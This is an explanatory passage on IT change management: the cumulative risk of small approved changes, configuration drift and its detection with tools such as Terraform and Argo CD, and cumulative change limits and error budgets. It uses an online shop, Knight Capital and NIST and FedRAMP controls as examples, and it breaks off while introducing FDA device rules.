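Suppose the shop has eight web servers, each of which may open up to 40 connections to the database, for a total of 320. The database accepts 500. The web team wants faster pages and asks to raise the limit to 60 per server. The reviewer works out that this allows 480 connections, which is under 500, and approves it. The same week, the database team asks to lower the database's limit from 500 to 400 to free some memory. A different reviewer sees that the web servers can open at most 320 connections and approves that change too. Both teams make their changes on Wednesday night.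 The web servers can now try to open up to 480 connections to a database that accepts only 400.

Nothing goes wrong until Saturday, when the shop is busy enough to need more than 400. Whoever investigates will probably check Saturday's changes first, then Friday's.

Both reviewers checked the arithmetic against the live system, and both were right at the time. But the two requests were pending at once, so neither change was in the live system when the other was reviewed. If the changes had been a month apart, the second reviewer would have had a good chance of seeing the new figure.

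### Many small risks

A failure rate that looks negligible for one change may not be negligible for a year's worth. If each change fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n changes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of changes | Chance of at least one failure at 0.1% each | Chance of at least one failure at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
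| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

A failure rate of 0.1% is excellent for a template, but a shop that uses the template 1,000 times a year should expect about one failure a year and has a 63% chance of at least one. That risk is acceptable for the scanner rule but not for the script that deletes dormant customer accounts. The board looked at the 0.1% rate when it approved the template, but quite possibly nobody considered the risk over a year.

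The formula's assumption that changes fail independently is often wrong. If all 1,000 changes go through the same faulty rule checker, many may go wrong together. The shop would then have bad days less often than the formula predicts, but they would be much worse.

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of changes. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs among n changes, so 30 changes have 435 pairs and 60 have 1,770. If one pair in a thousand were harmful, a set of 30 changes would have about a 35% chance of containing at least one harmful pair. If one change in a thousand were faulty on its own, the chance of at least one faulty change in the same set would be 3%. Nobody can properly review that many pairs, since 435 would take more than seventy hours at ten minutes each.

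Most pairs of changes, such as loading next month's prices and adding a disk, don't interact. The pairs that deserve attention touch the same server, setting or network path, and finding them requires a record of what each change touched.

### Totals and combinations

Even two small approvals can together create a large risk. Suppose a shop keeps its warehouse systems, stock server, and customer database on separate networks. In January a reviewer approves a firewall rule that lets the warehouse network reach the stock server's network, so that scanners can look up items. She reasons that the worst an intruder in the warehouse could do is tamper with stock levels. In June another reviewer approves a rule that lets the stock server's network reach the customer database's network, so that the stock server can print customers' addresses on packing slips. He checks that the stock server is well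 maintained and that the rule covers only the one database. Together, the two rules could give an intruder in the warehouse a path to the customer database through the stock server.

Neither reviewer approved A reaching C. The firewall still blocks direct connections between them, but an intruder who steals a scanner and finds a flaw in the stock server's program can take over that server and read the customer database from there. The January reviewer's reasoning was correct for five months, then became wrong although nobody had changed her rule. The June reviewer could have caught this by asking what else could reach the stock server, but nothing in the request gave him a reason to.

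Now suppose the shop has 200 servers and a policy of installing security patches every month. Over two years, managers approve forty exceptions, each for a server whose software might break. Every exception is reasonable, since one unpatched server in 200 is a small risk. But if each unpatched server has a 0.5% chance of a break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in among the forty is 18%, even if no exception makes any other worse.

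| | Forty patching exceptions | Two firewall rules |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | The number of exceptions | The path the rules form together |
| Result of adding up the individual risks | A fair estimate of the total | Two small risks, with the path missing |
| Effect of withdrawing one approval | The total falls by about a fortieth | The path disappears |
| How someone could find it | Count the exceptions | Trace what can reach the customer database |

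Totals and combinations therefore need different kinds of review. A rule that sends the tenth exception to the board would have caught the patching problem long before the fortieth, but no practical limit on the number of changes would have caught the problem with the two firewall rules. The same system can have both problems, for example if one of the unpatched machines is the stock server.

The earlier examples divide the same way. The checkout's wait is a total, because the harm depends on how far the setting has moved. The connection limits are a combination, and so is the Rogers crash, although there the approved change combined with existing settings rather than other recent changes.

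### When small steps are safer

The usual advice to make changes small is still sound, and the FCA's and DORA's findings on smaller releases support it. But splitting a change doesn't necessarily reduce the number of failures. If a large change has a 10% chance of failing and a team cuts it into ten pieces that each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one piece fails is still 9.6%. The benefit is that a failure will probably affect only a tenth of the work, and the team will know which tenth. These gains depend on how the team carries out the steps.

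Success at one step is good evidence for the next only if both steps do the same thing. In Cloudflare's staged software releases, every stage tests the same software, so a stage without problems is a reason to continue. Rogers' phases made different changes to the same network. People describe both approaches as gradual, which may be why it seems natural to carry confidence from one phase to the next.

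A step has to be small in its effects as well as its size. Rogers worked through its distribution routers one at a time, but the first one shared its routes with the core that served the whole country, so failures began within two minutes of the first deletion. To limit a step to one region, Rogers would have needed a core divided so that a flood of routes in one part couldn't reach the rest.

A team has to be able to see any harm from one step before it takes the next. At Optus, the monitoring data showed nothing abnormal after the firewall upgrade, but the company wasn't specifically monitoring emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. Ordinary calls were mostly getting through, so the upgrade looked like a success for about 13 hours. Taking the steps a day apart would have given the engineers time to notice a problem, but their monitoring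 would not have shown it.

Being able to reverse a change matters as much. Rogers had not set its routers to restore their previous configuration automatically when an engineer lost contact, although Xona Partners found it unclear whether this would have helped with the distribution routers. In the gradual database replacement, the shop can easily undo the first two steps. Going back is harder once new orders go to the new engine, and hardly possible after the shop removes the old one. The argument for small steps is weakest at that removal, even if it takes only a short command.

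Even when all these conditions hold, small steps protect the shop only from faults in the individual steps. The January and June firewall rules were as small as they could be. Each worked on the first attempt, an engineer could have deleted either in seconds, and the shop had five months between them to watch for trouble. None of this would have prevented the path to the customer database, because neither rule was faulty.

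## Finding and correcting configuration drift

Configuration drift is a difference between a system's actual and recorded configuration that no authorised change explains. It can occur when an engineer opens a port during an outage and forgets to close it, or when a new release reaches only seven of eight servers. By contrast, both firewall rules that opened a path to the customer database were on record, so anyone who traced them could have found the path. Software can find drift but not the accumulated effect of recorded changes, and a team that confuses the two may take a clean drift report as proof that a system is much as its reviewers left it.

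### Three states of one server

The shop's stock server has a declared state, the configuration the shop has recorded for it in code or in a database, and a live state, its actual configuration now. It also has a reviewed baseline from a year ago, when the board examined the whole server.

| Setting | Reviewed baseline, a year ago | Declared state today | Live state today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners that may connect | 40 | 100 | 100 |
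| Access to the customer database | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remote administration port | Closed | Closed | Open |

Only the open port is drift. The other two rows show accumulation, because the sixty extra scanners came through the pre-approved template and the database access came through the June firewall rule.

A drift tool compares the last two columns, so it would report the open port. Once somebody closed the port, the tool would report no differences, but the server would still accept two and a half times as many scanners as at its last full review, and an intruder could still use it to reach customers' data. Approved changes update the declared and live states together, so the tool finds no difference between them, however much both have changed since the review.

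A server that nobody has touched since its last review can also drift if the declared state changes and the server misses the update.

In tools and research, "drift" often refers more loosely to any difference between live systems and the code that describes them. That includes authorised changes that an engineer made by hand and hasn't yet copied into the code, so someone needs to check a drift report against the change records before calling any difference unauthorised.

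### Where drift comes from

Many organisations now describe their servers, networks and permissions in files, which is called infrastructure as code. A program such as Terraform reads the files and creates or alters the real resources to match. Drift starts when someone changes those resources without using the files. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with a major cloud provider to explain why engineers do this. During an incident, a direct command is quicker than editing the code. When tuning performance, an engineer may try ten values in an afternoon, and deploying code for each would be tedious. When looking for a fault, an engineer may switch on extra logging and intend to remove it later. In each case, drift results because engineers never copy the result back into the code or never clean up.

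Partial rollouts cause drift even when nobody bypasses the process. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) notes that bugs in infrastructure code or in a cloud provider's interfaces can create a server without its intended security settings, sometimes without showing an error.

Automatic scaling adds servers when traffic rises, so the live number differs from the number in the code. If the organisation authorised the scaling rule, the difference isn't really drift, but tools report it anyway.

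Suppliers also change their customers' systems. Software updates install themselves, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024, and may alter settings. Reach Security (2026), a security vendor, says frequent software updates are one reason correctly configured security tools soon work less well than they should.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how common drift is. Firefly, which sells drift detection tools, surveyed "hundreds" of infrastructure professionals for its 2026 report. According to Firefly's *The Agentic Era Widened IaC's Maturity Gap* (2026), 48% of teams change production systems outside their code several times a week. One in five respondents had no process for detecting or correcting drift, and only 7% could correct it automatically within an hour. The same source says 35% linked drift to multiple costly incidents in the past year, but the report's landing page, *The State of IaC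 2026* (2026), gives the figure as a third and refers to "a costly production incident", so it is unclear whether these respondents had one such incident or several. The landing page also says drift caused significant downtime for 8%.

Firefly benefits from high numbers, but the survey could also understate the problem, since teams that never look for drift don't know how much they have. Datadog, a monitoring company, reported in 2024 that at least 38% of organisations using AWS, Amazon's cloud, had deployed workloads or taken sensitive actions by hand in production within a 14-day period. That figure measures manual work rather than drift, because some of those organisations may have approved the work and updated their code afterwards.

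### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after failing to update one server. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

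Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old feature called Power Peg had once done this too, using a counter to stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to a different part of the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

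In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The gradual installation didn't reveal the mistake because the exchange's programme didn't start until 1 August.

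That morning seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market regardless of how many shares it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working. This made things worse because the flagged orders now activated Power Peg, which was still on those servers.

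Starting at about 8.01, before the market opened at 9.30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails were a warning, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The eighth server drifted without changing, because Knight updated the intended configuration but not that server. The missed update would probably have done much less damage if Knight had not earlier left old code in place, moved that code's counter and reused its flag. According to the SEC, Knight could have found the missed server with a simple double-check of the installation, and the broken counter with a retest in 2005. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what SEC (2013) describes as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

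### Checking files

File integrity monitoring is the simplest method of detection. A program stores a hash of each important file, which is a short code that is practically certain to change if the file changes. It recalculates the hashes at intervals and reports any that differ. Somebody then looks for a change record that matches the file and the time.

This method detects an engineer's manual edits to the stock program's settings file. It doesn't detect a firewall rule stored by the cloud provider, a value that exists only in a running program's memory, or a new server that nobody has added to the monitoring.

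Comparing each server's files only with their own earlier versions would also have missed Knight's fault, since nothing on the eighth server had changed. Checking the files against the approved release, or against the other seven servers, would have shown the problem before the market opened.

The stored codes need updating after every authorised change. If an engineer accepts all the new codes at once after a monthly patch, she also accepts any unauthorised edit made since the last check.

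### Comparing live systems with their code

Terraform works with three descriptions of a system: the configuration files that engineers write, a state file listing the resources Terraform manages, and the cloud provider's current data about those resources. The command `terraform plan` refreshes the state from the provider, compares it with the configuration files, and lists the actions that would make the live system match the files.

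*Manage resource drift*, a tutorial by Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, uses one server as its example. The code gives the server a group of firewall rules that allows remote login on port 22. The reader then runs a command outside Terraform that replaces this group with one that opens port 8080. A "refresh-only" plan shows the replacement but proposes no repair, while an ordinary plan would propose restoring the original group. An engineer who runs Terraform for an unrelated purpose can therefore reverse a colleague's manual change unless she reads the whole plan first.

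Terraform detected the new group only because someone had attached it to a server that Terraform already managed. Yang and colleagues note that Terraform cannot discover resources created entirely outside it, such as a new subnet. If somebody at the shop set up a second stock server by hand and opened it to the internet, the plan could still show no changes. Commercial tools search the whole cloud account for such resources, but they must query the provider constantly, which costs money and delays detection.

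A plan also has to run successfully before it can detect drift. In *Demo*, Bhagvanthakur (2026) describes testing a drift tool called tfdrift on more than 150 Terraform workspaces, each managing its own set of resources. At first 80% of the scans failed because files with input values were missing. Finding those files automatically raised the success rate to 85%. Roughly one workspace in seven still had no result, and a summary that counts only the differences found would make those workspaces appear free of drift.

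Too many alerts cause a similar problem, because people stop reading them. In the same test, Bhagvanthakur introduced 62 differences, of which 34 came from automatic scaling and only eight affected security. The tool ranks each difference by the type of resource and setting, with firewall rules and access permissions at the top and labels at the bottom. Showing only the top two of four levels cut the alerts from 62 to 17, and ignoring expected differences such as scaling cut them to 12. The remaining 12 included seven of the eight security changes, which is 87.5%, although the paper reports 94%.

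These differences were planted in a test environment, so their mix is not evidence about real systems. The ranking also doesn't depend on the new value, so a rule for one scanner and a rule for the whole internet would rank equally. The paper leaves including the new value to future work.

### Continuous reconciliation

Some tools keep comparing the live system with its declared state and can correct the system when the two differ. Argo CD does this for Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines. Engineers keep the declared state as files in Git, which records every version of a file, and Argo CD compares those files with the cluster.

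According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* (version 3.2.1 documentation), automatic synchronisation applies new versions of the files, normally within three minutes. By default, Argo CD doesn't react to manual changes in the cluster, but an optional setting called self-heal makes it restore the declared state, after five seconds unless the team chooses another delay. Also by default, Argo CD leaves running anything that engineers have deleted from the files, unless they turn on an option called pruning. A program the team thinks it has retired can therefore stay live, much as Power Peg did.

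Argo CD covers only what the files describe. Other software in the cluster may legitimately change the same settings. Where teams can't prevent this, they can exclude particular fields from Argo CD's comparison. Each exclusion removes a false alarm but also hides any real tampering with that field. Exclusions can also fail. Red Hat's *Cluster autoscaler doesn't respect ignoreDifferences field in gitops application config* describes a case in which Argo CD kept reporting automatic scaling as drift even though the customer had excluded it.

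Reconciliation also doesn't check whether the declared state is a good one. If the files in Git describe a server with a path to the customer database, Argo CD will maintain that path. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) treats this check as a separate task and presents Archer, a tool that compares a cluster with a model of its intended architecture. If the shop's model were the design that the board had reviewed, and showed the customer database as isolated, such a tool could flag the June rule. But if someone updated the model after every approved change, the model would change along with the system, and the tool could miss the rule.

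### Revert, adopt or escalate

Once a tool finds a difference, the team can revert the live system to match the code, update the code to match the change, or escalate the decision to a change authority or the security team. HashiCorp's tutorial *Run a refresh-only operation* presents a choice between keeping the change and reverting it, which is enough there because the reader made the change and knows why. In practice, the team needs to find out who made the change before it chooses.

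| What the team finds | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| A matching change record, but nobody updated the code | Adopt it, and link the code update to the record |
| A known engineer, no approval, and nothing depends on the change | Revert it and tell the engineer |
| A known engineer, no approval, and a service now depends on it | Keep it until a fixed date and submit a normal change |
| Nobody can explain it | Escalate it as a possible break-in, and save the logs and the configuration before altering anything |

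In the last row, if an intruder opened the port on the stock server, closing it does not remove the intruder and may destroy the evidence of how they got in. This case is easy to get wrong because reverting feels safe.

### How adoption turns into approval

Adoption is the easiest response because it changes nothing in the live system. Drift tools make it even easier. For example, when something changes outside the code, Firefly's product automatically generates a pull request, which is a proposed code update for a colleague to review.

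Suppose a tool finds an administration port open on a server and proposes updating the configuration code to match. The reviewer sees one changed line, confirms that the port is open, and approves the update because the code now matches the server. Nobody has asked whether the port should be open. The next drift report is clean, and an auditor looking for approval of the change finds the reviewer's name and a date.

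In HashiCorp's tutorial, the reader imports the security group that opens port 8080. Both the original rule and the new one accept connections from any address on the internet. The import steps cover only how to write the code correctly, which is reasonable for an exercise but would be inadequate as a change process.

Routine adoption therefore lets changes that nobody assessed as proposals accumulate in the declared state. If the shop adopted two manual changes a month, its code would match its servers exactly after a year but would include 24 such changes. A partial remedy is to label each of these updates as adopted drift and require the reviewer to say whether she would have approved the change if it were not already live. The label also lets the shop count these updates so that it can enforce any limit on their total.

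### When automatic reversal undoes a repair

Automatic reversal avoids this problem but can interfere with an emergency fix. Suppose the shop's payment provider slows down, and the on-call engineer manually raises the checkout timeout from 10 seconds to 30. With self-heal on, Argo CD restores the 10-second timeout almost at once. If the engineer doesn't notice, she will see orders still failing, conclude that the timeout was not the cause, and try something more drastic.

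Turning off self-heal doesn't fully solve this. Automatic synchronisation still runs when somebody commits a new version of the files, so an unrelated update on Monday could restore the 10-second setting when the engineer is no longer there. Engineers also can't use Argo CD's rollback function while automatic synchronisation is on. They can pause synchronisation for a single application, but if the application was generated from a shared template (an ApplicationSet), changing its own setting has no effect.

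An on-call engineer needs to know how to pause reconciliation for the affected system, and to have practised it. The pause should expire by itself or alert someone. Otherwise, the protection against drift may stay off for months. After the emergency, reviewers decide whether to put the new value into the code or let the tool restore the old one.

A tool that enforced the intended release on every server would have repaired Knight's eighth server. But one that returned servers to their previous release when errors appeared would have repeated the staff's mistake with the other seven. Restoring an earlier configuration is safe only if it is still compatible with the work the system now receives.

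### What NIST's controls require

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* reproduces the catalogue's configuration controls and shows which ones cloud providers need for each certification class.

CM-2 requires an organisation to document a current baseline configuration, keep it under control, and review and update it at intervals it chooses, in circumstances it specifies, and whenever it installs or upgrades components. According to NIST's explanatory text, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, maintaining baselines means creating new ones as systems change.

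NIST's baseline is therefore closer to the declared state than to the reviewed baseline. The shop could keep its baseline current by adding each approved scanner rule, without anyone examining the whole server. CM-2's periodic review could catch accumulation, but only if the reviewer compares the current version with the one from the last full review. A control enhancement, CM-2(3), requires organisations to keep a chosen number of earlier versions. Its stated purpose is to support rollback, but the old versions would also allow this comparison.

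CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change it controls, review each proposed change of those types with explicit attention to security and privacy, and record the decision. The organisation must also keep records of the changes, monitor the work and oversee it through a designated group. In explanatory text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, NIST gives change advisory boards as an example of such a group and includes unscheduled and unauthorised changes in change control.

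The control doesn't mention pre-approval. An organisation could treat the approval of a template as the review for every change made under it, or it could leave routine changes out of the controlled types. Leaving them out is riskier because the duties to record and monitor changes apply only to the controlled types.

CM-6 requires organisations to choose the most restrictive settings that still let the system do its job, document and approve any exceptions, and monitor changes to the settings. Approving exceptions individually does not limit their number, so the forty patching exceptions in the earlier example could all comply.

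The parts that deal most directly with unauthorised changes are optional for most providers:

| Control | What it adds | FedRAMP classes that require it |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3(5) | An automatic security response when someone changes the baseline without authority | None |
| CM-3(7) | A periodic review to find unauthorised changes | None |
| CM-6(2) | Set actions in response to unauthorised changes to settings | D |
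| CM-8(3) | Automatic detection of unauthorised components, such as an unlisted server | C and D |

A Class C provider must therefore look for unknown components, but does not have to follow the control on searching for unauthorised changes to known ones. It must still monitor its settings under CM-6, which could catch many of the same changes if done properly. NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems*, SP 800-128 (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011), covers the whole subject and is meant to help organisations manage configurations with security in mind. NIST last updated it in October 2019, before the current revision of the controls.

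### Using AI agents to bring code up to date

Writing the code for an adopted change is slow, and researchers have begun giving the work to AI agents, systems built on an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands or calling tools. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, built one called NSync. It starts from the cloud provider's log of commands, which includes changes made without Terraform. A language model filters out irrelevant entries, such as those for a server that someone created and then deleted, and infers what the engineer was trying to do. The agent then finds the relevant code and writes an update. It checks the update with read-only tools, because testing a wrong one on a live system could cause an outage. Finally, it saves what it has learned for next time.

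The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases of drift that they had created in five public Terraform projects, which had between 47 and 1,930 resources. For comparison, they gave the model NSync used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general tools for editing files and running commands.

| System | Correct on one attempt | At least one correct in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose agent | 49% | 71% |
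| NSync without saved lessons | 76% | 95% |
| NSync | 80% | 97% |

The single-attempt figure is the better guide to everyday use, because the researchers knew the right answer and could tell whether any of three attempts matched it. A team with a new case of drift would have to judge for itself. At 80%, a team with twenty cases a month would get about four wrong updates. If attempts failed independently, three tries would raise the general-purpose agent from 49% to 87%, but it reached only 71%, so it must have failed repeatedly on some cases. Newer models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and would probably do better.

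The general-purpose agent sometimes decided that applying the existing code would fix the drift. This would have undone the engineer's change, which the tests meant to keep. Most of NSync's remaining errors were in the details of bringing new resources under Terraform's control, such as giving a name and an identifier in the wrong order.

The test of NSync counted an update as correct if it made the code match the live system, so an agent that wrote an intruder's firewall rule into the shop's code would have scored full marks. NSync is useful once someone has decided to adopt a change, but its accuracy is not evidence that an agent can make that decision.

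Abuzakuk and colleagues studied a different weakness. The tools an agent uses to look for drift may fail without an error message, and the agent can mistake an empty answer for a healthy system. Their system, RIVA, uses two agents. One goes through the specification and decides whether each requirement holds, while the other designs and runs the checks. In the main test, the first agent needed results from two different tools before reaching a conclusion.

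The test of RIVA used the model gpt-oss:120b and a Microsoft benchmark of general fault-finding tasks in cloud systems, not drift cases. When one tool returned empty text instead of data, RIVA completed 50.0% of tasks, against 27.3% for a single standard agent. With all tools working, the scores were 43.8% and 28.0%. A broken tool shouldn't improve RIVA's score, so these averages are probably rough, but RIVA beat the single agent in both conditions. It still failed at least half the tasks, which is too many for a team to rely on it alone.

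Ordinary drift tools can also fail silently. One inexpensive safeguard is to keep a deliberate difference on a test server, such as a wrong label, and have someone investigate on any day the drift report omits it.

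## Setting limits on the running total of small changes

Even a perfect drift report can't show how far approved changes have moved a system since its last full review. An organisation needs a cumulative limit to track this, which is a rule that sends work to review when the total of small changes, or the state they produce, passes a set point. There are five main kinds, and each would catch only some of the online shop's earlier problems.

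| Kind of limit | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A running total of points for each system over a period | Forty supplier computers added in eight days | Two firewall rules, five months apart, that together form a path |
| Comparison with the reviewed baseline instead of the previous state | A checkout wait that shrinks by 10% a month | A small difference with a large effect |
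| Rules that the resulting state must always satisfy | The path from the warehouse to the customer database | Any danger that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Expiry and re-approval of templates | A template that no longer suits the network around it | Changes that engineers have already made with it |
| Links between changes that serve one purpose | A database replacement recorded as four separate jobs | Unrelated changes that interact |

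Templates can expire after a number of uses as well as on a date. If the scanner template had expired after 50 uses, the CAB would have reviewed it again before engineers added the last ten of the year's sixty rules. Renewing the template doesn't change the rules already in place, so the approver should also ask which of them the warehouse still needs.

Linking changes requires a project field in the change record. If the four stages of the gradual database replacement shared one project, the board could review the whole plan, including the final removal of the old engine. Engineers may leave the field blank, so software should also suggest links, for example between changes that name the same supplier within two months. That would have grouped the forty supplier computers, but not the two firewall rules, which different people requested for different reasons.

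### Checking the state a change would produce

The shop could have a rule that nothing in the warehouse may reach the customer database, either directly or through other machines. To check a proposed connection, a program adds it to the list of connections the firewall allows and follows them outward from the warehouse. In January, the path ends at the stock server. In June, it continues to the customer database, so the check fails before an engineer applies the change. The reviewer sees the whole path and might suggest that the customer system send addresses for the packing slips to the stock server, so that the stock server needs no access to the database.

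The same method works for quantities. Suppose a rule requires the web servers' connections to stay within the database's limit. The web team's request for 480 connections passes because the limit is 500. The database team's request to lower the limit to 400 then fails, as long as the program counts authorised changes that have not yet been made.

Google's reliability engineers have adopted a similar approach. In an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, they define a "hazard" as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions become bad enough. A system can stay in that state for a long time before anything happens, as the shop did after June, so engineers who look for hazards have much longer to act than those who wait for a failure.

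Rules can also be too broad. The shop's website has to reach the customer database through its web servers, so a rule against every indirect path from the internet would stop the shop from trading. The shop has to list the paths it permits, and someone has to limit and review that list, or it will grow as the forty patching exceptions did.

### The running total as an algorithm

A running total needs a score for each change. Suppose a firewall rule for one scanner scores 1 point, access for one supplier's computer scores 2, and a change to a timeout or a connection limit scores 3. These values and the thresholds below are only illustrations. Before a standard change goes ahead, the change software does the following:

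1. Score the change by what it alters.
2. Find every system the change affects, and add the points to each system's total, whoever made the request.
3. Add up each system's points for the past 30 days, including the new change.
4. Add up each system's points since its last full review, including the new change.
5. If the 30-day total is above 20 or the total since the last review is above 100, hold the change and send it to the change authority. Otherwise, let it go ahead as a standard change.
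6. Attach to any held change the combined difference between the reviewed baseline and the state the change would produce.
7. Set the totals to zero only after the change authority has reviewed the system as a whole, and save the state it approved as the new reviewed baseline.

The running total has to be kept for each system rather than each engineer, because several engineers can change the same system. If four engineers each add ten supplier computers, each has used only 20 points, but the stock server has received 80. The software should also add the points when it authorises a change, not when the engineer finishes the work. Otherwise, ten requests that arrive together would all be checked against the same old total and pass.

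An emergency change shouldn't wait for this check, but its points should still count toward the running total. The points for any manual change the team later adopts into its code should count too.

The length of the window matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the shop had a limit of 20 points per calendar month, and its engineers made these changes to the stock server:

| Date | Changes | Points | Total for the calendar month | Total for the past 30 days |
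|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Five scanner rules | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 28 January | Access for four supplier computers | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| 30 January | Two changed limits | 6 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 February | Access for five supplier computers | 10 | 10 | 29 |
| 4 February | Three changed limits | 9 | 19 | 38 |

The total reaches 19 points in each month, so nothing goes to review, although the server has received 38 points of changes in ten days. A rolling 30-day window would hold the change for the first supplier computer on 2 February, because that change would bring the total to 21. The reviewer would then get one comparison with the baseline instead of eleven separate records from January.

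A rolling window can still miss slow accumulation. A team that uses 19 points every 30 days never exceeds the limit of 20, because old points drop out of the window even if nobody has reviewed the changes. The total since the last review keeps growing, and at that pace it passes 100 after a little over five months.

Points measure how much a team has done to a system, not how different the system has become. If engineers add ten scanners and then remove them, they use 20 points and leave the server as it was. For a single important setting, it is simpler to compare the proposed value with the reviewed one. The shop could let the checkout's wait fall to no less than 24 seconds, which is 20% below the reviewed 30. Two reductions of 10% would bring it to 24.3 seconds, and a third would bring it to 21.9, so the third would go to review. The template's own limit would have allowed that reduction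 and every later one.

### How many reviews a limit creates

If an organisation makes 2,000 standard changes a month and 3% of them trigger a review, it has 60 reviews a month, or about three each working day. These take 30 hours a month at half an hour each, which a few people can fit around their other work, or 120 hours at two hours each, which is most of a full-time job. Spending five minutes on each of the 2,000 changes would take about 167 hours.

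The share of changes that trigger a review depends on the scores and the threshold. A full review resets a system's total to zero, so the system must collect more than 20 points before it needs another. If the month's 2,000 changes total 3,000 points, and each affects only one system, there can be at most 150 reviews a month on average (3,000 ÷ 20). The actual number would probably be much lower, because points on rarely changed systems expire after 30 days. With a threshold of 50, the maximum average would be 60 reviews a month.

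A manager can decide how many reviews her staff can do properly and set the threshold to match. A threshold set this way reflects staffing rather than risk, so she should give critical systems a lower one and accept more reviews for them.

### Google's error budget

Google's error budgets limit changes according to the harm users experience, without scoring or counting the changes. The team sets a target for the service, known as a service-level objective, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully. The error budget is the remaining 0.1%. In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail on 1,000 of them. If it has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service meets its target again.

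Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes, so it makes sense to slow down changes when errors rise. An error budget also covers unforeseen interactions, because it counts errors regardless of cause. A team can make 5,000 harmless changes without using any of the budget, whereas a limit on the running total would trigger many reviews.

Google's *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) also addresses the calendar problem, comparing a fixed month with a rolling period. If a team overspends a monthly budget on day 1, its releases are frozen for the rest of the month. If it overspends on day 28, the budget may reset before its next release, so it may not have to stop at all. The paper recommends a rolling period because calendar boundaries don't affect how users experience failures. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*,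 however, lets a freeze end when "the month resets", and suggests a quarterly reset for mature services with targets above 99.99%.

An error budget works best when harm comes in small amounts. At a 99.9% target, a 30-day budget equals about 43 minutes of complete outage. An hour in which half of all requests fail uses 70% of it, according to Google Cloud. A complete outage of 24 hours uses 33 months of budget, and the team stops releasing only after its users have lost a day of service. The budget also gives no warning before such a failure. Rogers' first five phases caused no incident, so they would have used none of a budget, and the sixth would have gone ahead.

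A count of failed requests misses some kinds of harm. If an intruder copied the customer database through the stock server, every request to the shop could still succeed. Google's engineers write in the USENIX article that error budgets suited products that were mostly simple web services, but that some losses must now never happen. They describe these as having "error budgets of zero" and give privacy breaches, data loss and failures to comply with regulations as examples.

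Release freezes can also lead to failures. Hilton and colleagues report unusually many in the week after a freeze for Black Friday or New Year, as all the accumulated changes reach users. They treat a freeze as a last resort. A team might first spend half its time on reliability until the service recovers, or appoint one person to analyse the failures and recommend repairs. A running total that blocked all work on a system would create the same backlog, so the review has to follow quickly, preferably the same day.

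The shop could use both methods. A running total triggers a review of a system before anything has gone wrong, and the error budget shows whether the scores are too lenient. If a service has used half its error budget, for example, the shop could halve the points threshold until the budget recovers.

### FedRAMP's rules don't add changes up

FedRAMP's notification rules apply to each significant change separately and don't account for the combined effect of several changes. They don't require a provider to compare its service with the version an assessor last examined, or to treat ten related adaptive changes as one transformative change.

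The nearest thing to a running total is FedRAMP's requirement that providers keep 12 months of notifications available in a machine-readable format. An agency could analyse a year of notifications, but FedRAMP doesn't require it. The analysis would also miss routine recurring changes, such as updating firewall rules and tuning performance settings, because they are exempt from notification. At a certified provider, the January and June firewall rules and the reductions in the checkout wait might therefore never have appeared among the notifications.

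The exemption exists because agencies assess a provider's change management procedures when they decide whether to authorise the service, as FedRAMP's draft guidance of May 2025, *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, points out. Routine work under those procedures has therefore had a kind of advance approval. But an agency that finds a procedure sound has not examined the combined effect of using it several hundred times. An investigator could still reconstruct the total afterwards from the provider's evaluation records.

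### Medical devices and the last cleared version

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers of many medical devices to consider the running total of small changes. Before selling such a device, a manufacturer submits a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. After the FDA clears the device, the manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use.

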